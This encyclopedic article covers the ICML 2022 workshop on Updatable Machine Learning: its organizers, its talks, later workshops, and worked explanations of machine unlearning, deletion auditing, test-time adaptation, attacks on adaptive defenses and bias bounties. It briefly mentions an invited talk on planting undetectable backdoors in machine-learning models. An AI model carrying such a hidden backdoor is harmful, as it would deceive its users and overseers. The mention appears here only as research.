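# UpML: The ICML 2022 Workshop on Updatable Machine Learning

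## The workshop, its organizers and its program

UpML, short for Updatable Machine Learning, was a one-day workshop on how to change a machine learning model after people have started using it. It was held on Saturday 23 July 2022 in Baltimore, Maryland, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main research conferences. dblp's *International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML 2022* (2022) dates the conference to 17–23 July, so the workshop fell on its last day. Ayush Sekhari was the lead organizer, working with Gautam Kamath and Jayadev Acharya, and the program had fourteen talks and a poster session. The organizers used "updatable machine learning" to mean any method for changing a trained model after deployment with fewer resources than training it again would take. The methods discussed shared this aim but had rather little in common technically.

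### Training, deployment and the cost of starting over

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. The most common type is the classifier. *Updates-Leak* (2019), a paper on attacks that reconstruct the data used to update a model, defines a classifier as a function that maps a data sample to a list of probabilities, one for each possible class, that add up to 1. Given a photograph of a mole, a medical classifier might return 0.9 for "harmless" and 0.1 for "melanoma". During training, an optimization algorithm works through a set of examples, the training set, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Deployment is when the model goes into use, on inputs its developers did not choose.

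Developers can also continue training an existing model. *Updates-Leak* describes an update as taking a trained model M and a new set of examples D, running the same optimization algorithm from M's current parameters, and returning a changed model M′. Continuing training to adapt a general model to a narrower task is usually called fine-tuning. In retraining from scratch, the developer instead discards the old parameters and trains a new model on the corrected dataset.

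The distinction matters most for removing data, which is harder to do with little compute than adding it. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100,000 patient records and one patient then withdraws consent. If the hospital retrains on the other 99,999, the withdrawn record has no part in the new model. If it only fine-tunes the old model on more records, it starts from parameters that the withdrawn record helped to set, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the record's influence goes away.

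The organizers argued against retraining because it took so much time and money. Sekhari, Kamath and Acharya wrote in *Updatable Machine Learning* that the best models of the day took weeks and millions of dollars to train, and that problems may well be discovered only after deployment. For example, a model may leak private data or prove vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, to make the model get them wrong. A developer may also want to impose a new requirement on a finished model, such as fair treatment of different subgroups. In each case the straightforward remedy is to correct the data or the training procedure and retrain from scratch, which means spending the time and money again. Such problems also arise at different times. Deletion requests in particular can come in one at a time for as long as the model is in service,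 and a developer who retrained for each one would have to keep retraining throughout.

The argument is hard to dispute, but it shows only that retraining is expensive. It doesn't show whether a cheaper method would work as well, and the answer may differ among the defects on the organizers' list. A developer who updates a model for fairness can measure its error rate on the affected subgroup before and after, but there is no comparably simple test for whether one person's record still influences the parameters.

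### The organizers and their call for papers

All three organizers came to the subject from machine unlearning, which means changing a model so that it is as if it had never been trained on chosen data. The year before the workshop, they and Ananda Theertha Suresh published *Remember What You Want to Forget*, a paper on unlearning algorithms, at NeurIPS, another leading conference. Sekhari earned a doctorate at Cornell, was later a postdoc at MIT, and moved to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in July 2025 to work on protein engineering. Kamath, who lists UpML among the workshops he chaired, was at the University of Waterloo for years and works on data privacy and on statistical methods that work even when some of the data are bad.

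The organizers invited work well beyond their own specialty. UpML (2022) listed nine topics in its call for papers. The first was methods for updating a model after deployment for robustness to corruptions (such as blurred or noisy inputs), fairness, domain shifts, privacy, or "additional safety constraints". Machine unlearning was a separate topic. Others included efficient fine-tuning, updates over limited communication links, trade-offs between memory and computation, and the long-term social effects of updatable systems. Another topic was threats to such systems. The attacks in *Updates-Leak* are an example, because they show that an update can reveal the data used to make it.

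The organizers did not elaborate on the phrase about safety constraints, and the only added constraint they described in the call was fairness between subgroups. There is little reason to read the phrase as anticipating the later worry that models could help someone build a weapon.

The organizers deliberately kept the bar for entry low. Authors submitted signed abstracts of four pages plus references, in any format, by 16 May 2022 (extended from 12 May), and heard back on 13 June. Reviewers read each abstract lightly for originality, relevance, interest and clarity. The organizers welcomed work that had already appeared elsewhere if it might start a conversation between research communities. There were no formal proceedings, so authors could publish later at another venue. Submissions went through OpenReview, which many conferences use to make papers and reviews public, but the organizers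 turned off the public features so that only the program committee could see the submissions.

Acceptance to the workshop is therefore weak evidence that a result is correct, and the public record of the posters depends on what the organizers and authors chose to put online. One accepted paper from outside the spotlight sessions is on record because a co-author, Chhabra (2022), announced it in *Our paper "Updatable Clustering Via Patches" has been accepted for publication*, on the website of a laboratory at the University of California, Davis. Clustering is the sorting of unlabeled data into groups, so at least one contribution was about something other than the classifiers and large neural networks that dominated the talks.

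### The talks

The workshop ran from 8:55 a.m. to 5:30 p.m. UpML (2022) scheduled five half-hour invited talks, an hour and a half of short "spotlight" talks that the organizers picked from the accepted papers, and two hours of posters. Authors who could not travel sent two-minute videos, but all nine spotlight talks were in person. The organizers had announced the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser as a speaker, but the program instead lists Or Zamir, one of her co-authors on the work about hidden backdoors that the talk covered.

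The table lists the invited talks first, then the spotlights in the order of ICML's *Spotlight talks 1* and *Spotlight talks 2* (2022).

| Speaker or authors | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Or Zamir (invited) | Planting undetectable backdoors in Machine Learning models | Security: hidden triggers in a model |
| Aaron Roth (invited) | An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties | Fairness: rewards for finding groups a model serves badly |
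| Chelsea Finn (invited) | Adapting Deep Networks to Distribution Shift with Minimal Assumptions | Distribution shift |
| Nicolas Papernot (invited) | What does it mean to unlearn? | Unlearning |
| Zico Kolter (invited) | Test-time adaptation via the convex conjugate | Test-time adaptation |
| Ullah and Arora | From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning | Unlearning |
| Thopalli, Turaga and Thiagarajan | Geometric Alignment Improves Fully Test Time Adaptation | Test-time adaptation |
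| Cohen, Smith and colleagues | Modeling the Right to Be Forgotten | Deletion of personal data |
| Kim, Oh and colleagues | Revisiting the Updates of a Pre-trained Model for Few-shot Learning | Fine-tuning on a handful of examples |
| Lee, Rajput and colleagues | Super Seeds: extreme model compression by trading off storage with computation | Compression |
| Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues | Beyond Tabula Rasa: Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning | Reuse of earlier work in reinforcement learning |
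| Gao, Choi and Artzi | Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering | Learning from users' reactions |
| Croce, Gowal and colleagues | How Adaptive are Adaptive Test-time Defenses? | Defenses that adapt while the model is in use |
| Gao, Zhang and colleagues | Comparing Model and Input Updates for Test-Time Adaptation to Corruption | Test-time adaptation |

Three of the fourteen talks dealt with unlearning or deletion: Papernot's, the one by Ullah and Arora, and the one on the right to be forgotten, the legal right to have personal data erased. Five dealt with distribution shift, where the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training set, or with test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model on the unlabeled inputs it receives in use. One of these five, the talk by Croce and colleagues, is a borderline case because the defenses it covered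 guard against deliberate attack rather than a change of conditions. The other six talks shared no single subject. Some were about reusing an existing model efficiently, while Zamir and Roth spoke about faults that might give a developer a reason to update one.

Unlearning, the organizers' own field, took up about a fifth of the program, and adaptation took up a larger share. No title concerns editing facts stored in a model or hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge in a model that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons. Titles are weak evidence, though, and a speaker may have mentioned either subject in passing.

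### Later meetings on the same ground

UpML appears to have met only once. At least five other ICML 2022 workshops held a second edition the next summer, including those on adversarial machine learning and formal verification, but ICML's *Workshops* (2023) does not list UpML. Kamath and Sekhari each list only the 2022 event on their websites. Several newer meetings have since covered parts of its subject, most of them concerned with generative models, which produce text or images instead of sorting inputs into classes.

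The closest in spirit to UpML is a series on unlearning and model editing at computer-vision conferences. Model editing is a targeted change to what a model outputs on one fact or kind of input, meant to leave the rest alone. ECCV's *The 1st Workshop on Unlearning and Model Editing* (2024), a half-day meeting in Milan on 29 September 2024, gave much the same reason as the UpML organizers had: large generative models cost too much to retrain whenever the need arises. Its examples of that need were different, with newly discovered safety risks listed before the wish to run a model on a device with little storage. Its topics also included compression and domain adaptation, so the mix was close to UpML's. Thakral, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2025), in *2nd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing*, repeated the case almost word for word for a meeting in Hawaii on 19 October 2025.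 The ECCV (2026) program lists the third edition, described by Masi (2026) in *The 3rd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing (U&ME)*, for the morning of 9 September 2026.

An ICML workshop on unlearning for generative AI, held in Vancouver on 18 July 2025, invited papers on removing "copyrighted data, PII, or hazardous knowledge" from language and image models (ICML, 2025; PII is personally identifiable information). Three of its eight organizers came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The organizers argued that this only suppresses bad outputs and leaves the underlying knowledge where an attacker can extract it, whereas the earlier case for unlearning had been mainly about cost. They asked for unlearning that a later user could not reverse by fine-tuning,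 and for model editing, neither of which appears in the UpML call. What is to be removed has also changed, though the shared word "unlearning" tends to hide this. A patient's record is an identifiable item in a dataset, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous may be spread over thousands of documents, most of them harmless on their own.

The adaptation side of UpML continued separately. ICML's *2nd Workshop on Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) kept UpML's format of four-page papers and no proceedings. ICML's *Continual Adaptation at Scale* (2026) put the argument about cost more strongly, saying that training the largest models had become too expensive for all but a few organizations. It added that nobody had an easy way to permanently add, remove or modify a model's skills. In computer vision, CVPR (2026) called for work on unlearning, including steering models without further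 training. In April 2026, Kamath announced that he would co-present a tutorial on unlearning at that year's ICML. The abstract of ICML's *Unlearning Data at Scale* describes the field as removing the influence of specific data "or suppress[ing] unwanted model outputs", so its definition also covers methods that suppress outputs without removing the data's influence.

Papernot took up that looseness in a workshop at the Vector Institute in Toronto on 28 and 29 July 2026. The participants included computer scientists, lawyers and a speaker from Ontario's privacy commissioner. Aloni Cohen, a co-author of the 2022 talk on the right to be forgotten, spoke about copyright. According to CleverHans' *Beyond Algorithms* (2026), the program of Papernot's research group, the participants divided into groups on privacy, copyright and safety. Each group was asked whether its motive for unlearning comes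 with well-defined goals and a threat model, an account of who might attack and with what access. Each was also asked when that motive requires exact unlearning, whose result has the same distribution as retraining without the deleted data, and when a less exact method is enough. The second day's questions were more practical. Some data might be impossible to remove without ruining the model, and when a model must unlearn a record, it is unclear whether another model trained on its outputs must unlearn it too.

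## What it means to unlearn training data

The question in the title of Papernot's invited talk, *What does it mean to unlearn?* (2022), has several answers, and a developer who satisfies one may fail another. ICML recorded no abstract for the talk, but Papernot had already co-written two papers on the question. The 2019 paper defined unlearning and reduced the computation it requires, and the 2021 paper criticized a family of definitions. Most of the answers compare the updated model with one trained from scratch on the retain set, the training data left after the developer removes the forget set. They all require someone to list the records to be forgotten, which is rarely possible when the aim is to remove a capability.

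### Exact unlearning

The strictest answer is exact unlearning. Training is partly random, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce. One procedure trains on a record and then unlearns it, and the other never uses the record. Unlearning succeeds if each possible model is as likely under the first procedure as under the second.

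Retraining from scratch meets this standard but requires repeating all the training computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce that computation by limiting in advance how far any one record's influence can spread. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, splits the data into shards, trains one model independently on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held the record.

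Suppose the hospital with 100,000 patient records split them into 20 shards of 5,000. When one patient withdraws consent, the hospital retrains only one of its 20 models, on the remaining 4,999 records, which is about a twentieth of the work. Slicing can reduce the work further. If the hospital adds each shard's records in 50 slices of 100 and saves a copy of the parameters before each new slice, it can restart from the last copy that predates the withdrawn record. This cuts the work by a further factor of 25.5 if the record was in the final slice. Averaged over all positions, the factor is only about 1.5, because removing a record from an early slice means redoing nearly all of the shard's training.

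Sharding also saves less time as requests accumulate. If 60 patients withdraw at once, about 19 of the 20 shards will probably contain at least one of them. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saved time only when there were fewer than three times as many requests as shards. With 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices, they measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for 8 requests on Purchase and 2.45 times for 18 requests on SVHN, two fairly simple datasets, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, an image-classification task with 1,000 classes, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had too few examples per class to learn from. Transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other data, reduced the loss to about two points.

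*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains a less obvious condition of the guarantee, which is that people must choose what to delete without reference to the published models. If someone studies the models first, their choice depends partly on how the data was randomly split, so the remaining records no longer look like a fresh random split. As a remedy, the paper proposes drawing each shard independently, so that a record can appear in more than one.

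The spotlight talk by Enayat Ullah and Raman Arora also concerned exact unlearning, but without shards. The full version, *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (Ullah and Arora, 2023), begins with gradient descent, the procedure behind most model training. Each step computes a gradient for every example, roughly the direction and strength with which that example pushes the parameters, and moves the parameters according to the average. Removing an example from the first step is easy. If four examples have gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5, and without the last example it is (4 × 5 − 8)/3 = 4. But the corrected step produces different parameters, which give every example a new gradient, so the developer must recompute all the later steps. Ullah and Arora call this problem adaptivity.

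Their solution is to train with enough added randomness that removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a small amount, ρ. When a deletion request arrives, the algorithm runs a random check that keeps the existing model with a probability of about 1 − ρ, and otherwise it recomputes. The distribution of models still matches that of retraining, so the unlearning is exact even though most requests leave the model unchanged. A stored tree of partial sums makes the check quick, and unlearning takes on average roughly ρ times as much computation as retraining. Ullah and Arora apply the exactness requirement to these stored sums as well as to the model, and call a guarantee that covers only the model "weak".

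Faster unlearning raises the excess risk, which is the gap between a model's average loss on new data and the lowest loss achievable. The results cover convex losses, for which training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. For the smoother of these losses, excess risk is of order 1/√n + √d/(nρ), where n is the number of records and d the number of parameters. With n = 1,000,000, d = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, both terms equal 0.001, so unlearning with a tenth of the computation of retraining would roughly double the excess risk.

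### Approximate unlearning and deletion capacity

Approximate unlearning allows the result to differ a little from retraining. The three UpML organizers and Suresh specified how much: Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, adapted their definition from differential privacy, a standard way to limit how far any one record can change an algorithm's output. Let A be the learning algorithm, Ā the unlearning algorithm, S the training set, and U a forget set of at most m records. T(S) stands for any statistics that the developer saved from training. The pair of algorithms is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every such S and U and every set W of possible models,

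Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ W] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

On the left, the developer trains on everything and then deletes U. On the right, the developer trains without U and then processes an empty deletion request. The inequalities mean that someone examining the final model cannot tell with much confidence which procedure produced it. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result with a 20% chance under one procedure has an 18.1% to 22.1% chance under the other. At ε = δ = 0, the two procedures are indistinguishable. Because Ā also runs on the right-hand side, the developer can add masking noise during unlearning instead of during training, so the original model doesn't lose accuracy to noise.

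An algorithm that answered every request with the same fixed model would satisfy the definition but be useless. Sekhari and colleagues therefore also asked how many records can be deleted while the model still works well. Deletion capacity is the largest number of deleted records, m, for which expected excess risk stays within a set level (0.01 in their paper), even if those m records are the worst possible choice. The choice of records matters even when unlearning is perfect. Suppose a model is just the average of 1,000 coin flips, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, and 500 of the flips are heads. Simple arithmetic can remove any flip exactly, but deleting 100 heads lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.44, and retraining on the remaining flips would give the same poor estimate.

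For convex losses, Sekhari and colleagues proved that their algorithm can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) records. A developer who relies on differential privacy alone, and ignores which records people want removed, can delete on the order of n/d^(1/2). For n = 1,000,000 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants, their algorithm can delete 100,000 records, compared with 10,000 using differential privacy alone.

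The gap comes from the amount of noise each approach needs. A differentially private learner has to hide the whole effect of any m records, which is of order m/n, so it adds noise of about that size to each of the d parameters. The total length of the noise is then about √d · m/n, and keeping this below a fixed level limits m to the order of n/√d. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm can delete more records because it uses the forget set. During training it saves the Hessian, a d × d table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. When a deletion request arrives, it subtracts the deleted records' share of that table and uses the rest to estimate the parameters that retraining would have produced. The error in this estimate is of order m²/n². The noise has to cover only that error, so its total length is about √d · m²/n², and keeping this below a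 fixed level allows m to be of order n/d^(1/4).

This does not carry over to large neural networks. The jump works because the algorithm's loss (with a small extra term where necessary) has a single lowest point, and the curvature at the old solution indicates where the new one lies. A neural network's loss has many low points, and retraining without a few records may end in a different one. Storing and inverting the Hessian is another obstacle, since it has 100 million entries in the example above and would have 10^18 for a model with a billion parameters. Sekhari and colleagues left non-convex losses to future work. Four years later, in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) wrote that efficient algorithms with guarantees were still lacking beyond the convex case. However, *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites three papers from 2025 on certified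 unlearning for neural networks or non-convex functions.

For convex losses, *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) closed the gap the 2021 paper left between the number of deletions that differential privacy permits and the number it provably rules out. It showed that a developer who stores only the model can unlearn on the order of nεα/√(d log(1/δ)) records, where α is the permitted excess risk, and that no algorithm can do better for every convex loss without storing more. The tenfold advantage in the example therefore comes from the saved Hessian. The constants ignored in the example also matter. With α = 0.01 and ε = 1, the 10,000 drops to 100 even before the logarithm is included, and similar factors reduce the 100,000. The figures are useful for comparing the two approaches, but a company should not plan its deletion service around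 them.

Huang and Canonne also studied deletion requests that arrive one after another. If an algorithm stores no extra statistics and leaves the model unchanged when there is nothing to delete, the ε values of successive rounds add up. Ten rounds at ε = 0.1 give ε = 1, which allows the two probabilities to differ by up to a factor of about 2.7.

### The auditability objection

A person who asks for their data to be deleted usually sees, at best, the resulting model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues, including Papernot, argued that this model cannot be used to determine whether the developer complied. They mainly criticized the practice of calling a record unlearned when the updated parameters are close to those of a model retrained without that record.

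Training updates a model's parameters in steps, and each step depends on the data only through the average gradient of a small batch of records.

Different batches can have the same average gradient, or averages so close that the difference is within the tolerance an auditor must allow for rounding errors between machines.

It appears that a developer can replace every batch in the training log that contains the deleted record with one that does not, without changing any of the saved parameters. Training could then produce the same model with or without the record.

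No one can prove from the parameters or the log that the developer unlearned the record. An audit can only check whether the developer ran a particular algorithm.

Thudi and colleagues call replacing batches "forging". They tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For a sample of training steps, they drew many random batches without the record and kept the one whose effect was closest to that of the original batch. With batches of 1,000, the resulting parameters were within about 0.000001 of the real ones, before any hardware noise. These results support premise 2 well in a simple setting, although the team presented them as initial and did not try larger models.

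Different datasets can give the same model. For example, the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) all lie on y = 2x, so least squares fits that line, and refitting without (3, 6) gives the same line. Nobody could tell from the line whether the third point was in the data. But a developer who responds to a request to delete that point by doing nothing has not cheated here, because honest retraining gives the same result.

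If the third point is instead (3, 9), the fitted line becomes y = 3.5x − 2, whereas retraining without that point still gives y = 2x. A developer who kept the old line could name a dataset that produces it without (3, 9), such as (1, 1.5) and (2, 5). This would not satisfy exact unlearning, which refers to the retain set the developer actually has. Forging in a neural network is subtler because the substitute batches do come from the retain set. But the developer picked them to reproduce the original model, and an honest run, which draws batches at random, would hardly ever select them.

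The objection therefore defeats any definition that counts a model as unlearned if some run without the record could have produced it. It is weaker against exact unlearning and the (ε, δ) definition, which both compare how often an algorithm produces each model. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could rig the sampling until the probabilities also match. But that would change the algorithm, which is what Thudi and colleagues want auditors to inspect. Ullah and Arora's method supports inspecting the algorithm, because its unlearning is exact but usually leaves the model unchanged, so comparing the parameters before and after would suggest that nothing had happened.

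Thudi and colleagues overstated their result when they wrote that it invalidates all existing approximate approaches. Elsewhere in the paper they accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees about the model, as long as someone verifies that the developer used them. Sharded training also remains valid under Bourtoule and colleagues' original assumption that the provider is honest. The objection does rule out replacing that assumption with an inspection of the finished model. Thudi and colleagues suggested using verifiable computation to establish exactly which data went into a calculation, but they conceded that a developer could still run the calculation on forged batches, so someone would also have to control where the data came from. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions based on retraining as generally not auditable, and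 replaces comparison with a retrained model with a condition of statistical independence that one can test on a model's outputs.

### How much a system has to store

Different datasets can yield the same model, which also causes trouble for honest developers. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies unlearning algorithms that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Several practical methods work this way or nearly so, including some that run training in reverse on the forget set. For instance, a learner that places a threshold at the smallest positive example returns 3 when the positive examples are 3, 5 and 9, and also when they are 3, 8 and 9. If the person behind the 3 asks for deletion, retraining would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. The unlearning algorithm receives identical inputs in both cases, so it cannot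 reliably get both right.

Radić and colleagues derived lower bounds on ε from this observation. One concerns the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws the boundary with the widest possible gap between two classes. For this classifier, no forget-only algorithm that keeps the model useful can guarantee any fixed ε across all datasets, even for single deletions. They also calculated how much information a model must carry to allow later deletions. In one case they constructed, a threshold learner has 1,000 examples from 1,024,000 possible positions. The ordinary threshold carries 10 bits of information about the data, but a model that allows near-exact deletion of up to 100 examples would need about 1,000 bits.

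Forget-only unlearning can still work for some learners. It would be easy for a model that stored its whole training set. It can also work for differentially private learners, because they limit how much a small group of records can change the output, so the retrained models cannot differ much. Radić and colleagues have not worked out the bounds for modern large models, but their result means that a forget-only method's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

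Giving the unlearning algorithm more information means storing more. Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, asked how many bits of storage deletion requires. For exact unlearning of linear classifiers, as Lu and colleagues report the result, the answer is the entire dataset. This is awkward when the purpose is privacy, because a company would have to keep everyone's records in order to be able to remove someone's. One way around it is to move some of the storage to the people concerned. Under the scheme of Kamath, Sekhari and Zhang (2023), in *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes*, each training example comes with a small encrypted "ticket" that its owner keeps for use in a later deletion request. (This is Pritish Kamath, not the UpML organizer.)

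Lu and colleagues changed the definition of unlearning instead. The usual definition protects against an attacker who knows the whole retain set, which they consider unrealistic if the system has discarded most of it. Under their definition, system-aware unlearning, everything the system stores after a deletion must look as if training had used only S′∖U, where S′ is a subset of the training data that does not depend on which records people later ask to remove. Suppose a support vector machine trained on 100,000 records has a boundary that depends on only 300 of them, the support vectors, and the system keeps only those. Deleting any of the other 99,700 records leaves the model unchanged. If someone asks to delete a support vector, the system retrains on the remaining 299, even though full retraining might have used some discarded record and drawn the boundary elsewhere.

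Lu and colleagues prove that the kept records reveal no more about the deleted ones than the full retain set would, even though a deleted record may have helped determine which others the system kept. Relaxing the definition in this way allowed them to give an exact algorithm for linear classification whose memory use grows more slowly than the dataset.

### Deletion as a right

The second spotlight paper on deletion, by Aloni Cohen, Adam Smith, Marika Swanberg and Prashant Nalini Vasudevan, started from the law. In a longer paper that year, *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) object that machine unlearning covers only model training, whereas people can ask for erasure from many other systems. Their simplest example is a public bulletin board. An earlier definition required that outsiders be unable to tell whether a user had deleted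 her data or had never taken part. No bulletin board can satisfy that definition, because other people have already read her posts.

Their own definition, deletion-as-control, lets the operator use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. Afterwards, the operator's internal state and future behavior may depend on her data only through effects it has already had on other people. Formally, the operator complies if its present state is a plausible outcome of a hypothetical replay in which everyone else sends the same messages as before and Alice sends none. If Bob copied one of Alice's posts onto the board, his copy may stay because it is one of his messages.

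This means that a company that trains a model with differential privacy, publishes it and deletes the dataset can ignore every later deletion request and still comply, to a degree set by ε and δ. The model's accuracy does not depend on how many people withdraw. Bourtoule and colleagues had rejected this idea in 2019 because they held that forgetting a record requires its influence to be zero. Differential privacy limits each record's influence but cannot reduce it to zero, since a model on which no record had any influence would have learned nothing.

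The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what the company owes Alice. A small, bounded trace of her data may be good enough if she wants nobody to be able to learn about her from the model. But if she withdrew because she did not want the company to benefit from her data, an unchanged model does very little for her.

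## Adapting, patching and editing a deployed model

Many faults in deployed models are unrelated to requests to remove data. A hospital may buy a camera whose photographs look different from those in the training set. Its model may do badly on one group of patients, or give an answer that was right last year and is wrong now. Researchers have developed a separate remedy for each case, and the remedies differ in which predictions they should change. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to new conditions and should improve every prediction made under them. A patch corrects poor performance on one group and should change predictions for that group only. Model editing corrects a single wrong answer and should also change any answers that follow from the correction.

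How well these corrections seem to work depends heavily on the test, and several published methods looked much worse once someone tested them harder.

### Adapting to unlabeled inputs

A deployed model's inputs come without correct answers, so the developer can't compute the training loss on them. An earlier method, TENT, instead minimizes the entropy of the model's predictions, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. This makes the model more confident in what it already predicts, but it is not obvious why that should make it more accurate.

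*Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels* (Goyal, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the work behind Kolter's talk, offers an explanation. In its first experiment, a small neural network used the correct labels to learn what loss a classifier should minimize on unlabeled images. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the learned loss was almost exactly a rescaled entropy. For a classifier trained with squared loss, it was a quadratic function instead. The right loss for adaptation seemed to depend on the loss used in training.

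To see why, write h for the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, and y for the correct label, as a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Many training losses have the form

L(h, y) = f(h) − y · h.

For cross-entropy, f(h) = log Σ e^(h_i). If training has fitted an example as well as possible, no small change to h reduces the loss. The slope is then zero, which means that y = ∇f(h). The model's own outputs thus supply an estimate of the label, and putting that estimate in place of y gives a loss that needs no label:

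L_conj(h) = f(h) − ∇f(h) · h.

For cross-entropy, ∇f(h) is the list of predicted probabilities p, and log p_i = h_i − f(h). Substituting these gives −Σ p_i log p_i, which is the entropy. For squared loss, f(h) is half the squared length of h, and the same steps give minus half the squared length, which is the quadratic function from the experiment.

If the classifier gives a mole logits of 2 for "harmless" and 0 for "melanoma", the probabilities are e²/(e² + e⁰) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 0.12. Then f(h) = log 8.39 = 2.127 and ∇f(h) · h = 0.881 × 2 = 1.762, so the loss is 0.365. An update that moved the logits to 2.2 and −0.2 would raise the probability of "harmless" to 0.92 and lower the loss to 0.286. The update would be the same if the mole were a melanoma, because the loss doesn't use the true label.

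The method's main weakness is that Goyal and colleagues' argument applies to new conditions only if the trained parameters are already reasonably good there. They left open which real-world shifts meet this requirement. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that errors accumulate when a model gives itself wrong labels.

The gains on standard tests are nevertheless large. When Goyal and colleagues adjusted only a small set of scale and shift parameters, the error fell from 29.54% to 12.51% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions, and from 61.89% to 45.36% on the harder ImageNet-C. These figures partly reflect tuning, because the team divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, which they chose using corruptions set aside for validation. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the error after entropy minimization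 was 41.15% without this step and 36.10% with it. A developer with no labeled examples of the new conditions would have to guess the temperature.

The theory is most useful for less common training losses, such as PolyLoss, for which entropy is not the natural choice. A classifier trained with PolyLoss on photographs of house numbers and then applied to handwritten digits had an error of 28.33% without adaptation, 14.28% with entropy minimization and 10.73% with the loss that the formula gives.

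ICML recorded no abstract for Finn's *Adapting Deep Networks to Distribution Shift with Minimal Assumptions* (2022), but the title fits MEMO, a method Finn had co-authored the year before. MEMO makes several altered copies of an input, averages the model's predictions on them, and updates the model to minimize the entropy of the average. If the model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another, each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, but their average is an even split, which has the maximum entropy of 0.693. The update therefore pushes the model toward predictions that are consistent across copies as well as confident. MEMO needs no special training beforehand and can work from a single input. In Goyal and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100-C, MEMO had an error of 38.52%, lower than that of plain entropy minimization. When both methods used a tuned temperature, MEMO's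 error was 37.38% and entropy minimization's was 36.10%. These tests ran MEMO on batches, so they did not measure how well it works on one input at a time.

### Adaptive defenses under attack

Unlike blur, an attacker can adapt to a model's defenses. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine published defenses that do extra computation on each input. Seven clean up the image before the model classifies it, and two adjust the model's internal computation. The attacker knew how each defense worked and could alter every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 of its range (2/255 for one defense).

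All nine defenses did worse in the re-test than their developers had reported. Accuracy on attacked images fell from a reported 51.0% to 3.7% for a defense that multiplied the computation by 518, and from 69.7% to 33.7% for another. The best score, 66.6%, was no higher than that of the same model without the defense. Four defenses weakened a model that was already robust. One of these took 40 times the computation and lowered accuracy on attacked images from 49.3% to 43.8%.

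Some of the original figures came from faulty tests. For one defense, the developers made attack images against the underlying model and then tried them on the defended one. But their attack software returned the original image whenever an attack failed, so most of the test images were unaltered. On 1,000 images, the defense scored 60.9% by that method and 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used altered versions of every image. The model without the defense scored 53.9%.

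These results show that a method that adapts a model well to accidental corruption, such as blur or noise, may not protect it against attackers. They are not evidence against using adaptation for accidental corruption, which Croce and colleagues accept as promising.

### Patching a model for one group

A company that runs a bias bounty pays outsiders to find groups that its model serves badly, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022), the paper behind Roth's talk, turns this into an automatic way of updating the model. A participant submits a rule g that defines a group and a model h that does better on that group than the current model. Participants must include h to show that improvement is possible, because some groups, such as photographs of covered faces, may be hard for any model.

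The algorithm checks the submission on a holdout set of labeled data reserved for this purpose. The gain in overall accuracy is the group's share of users multiplied by the fall in its error. If a group makes up 20% of users and its error falls from 25% to 10%, total error falls by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points. If the gain is large enough, the algorithm adds a rule that applies h to members of the group and the existing model to everyone else. The patch requires no retraining and cannot affect people outside the group.

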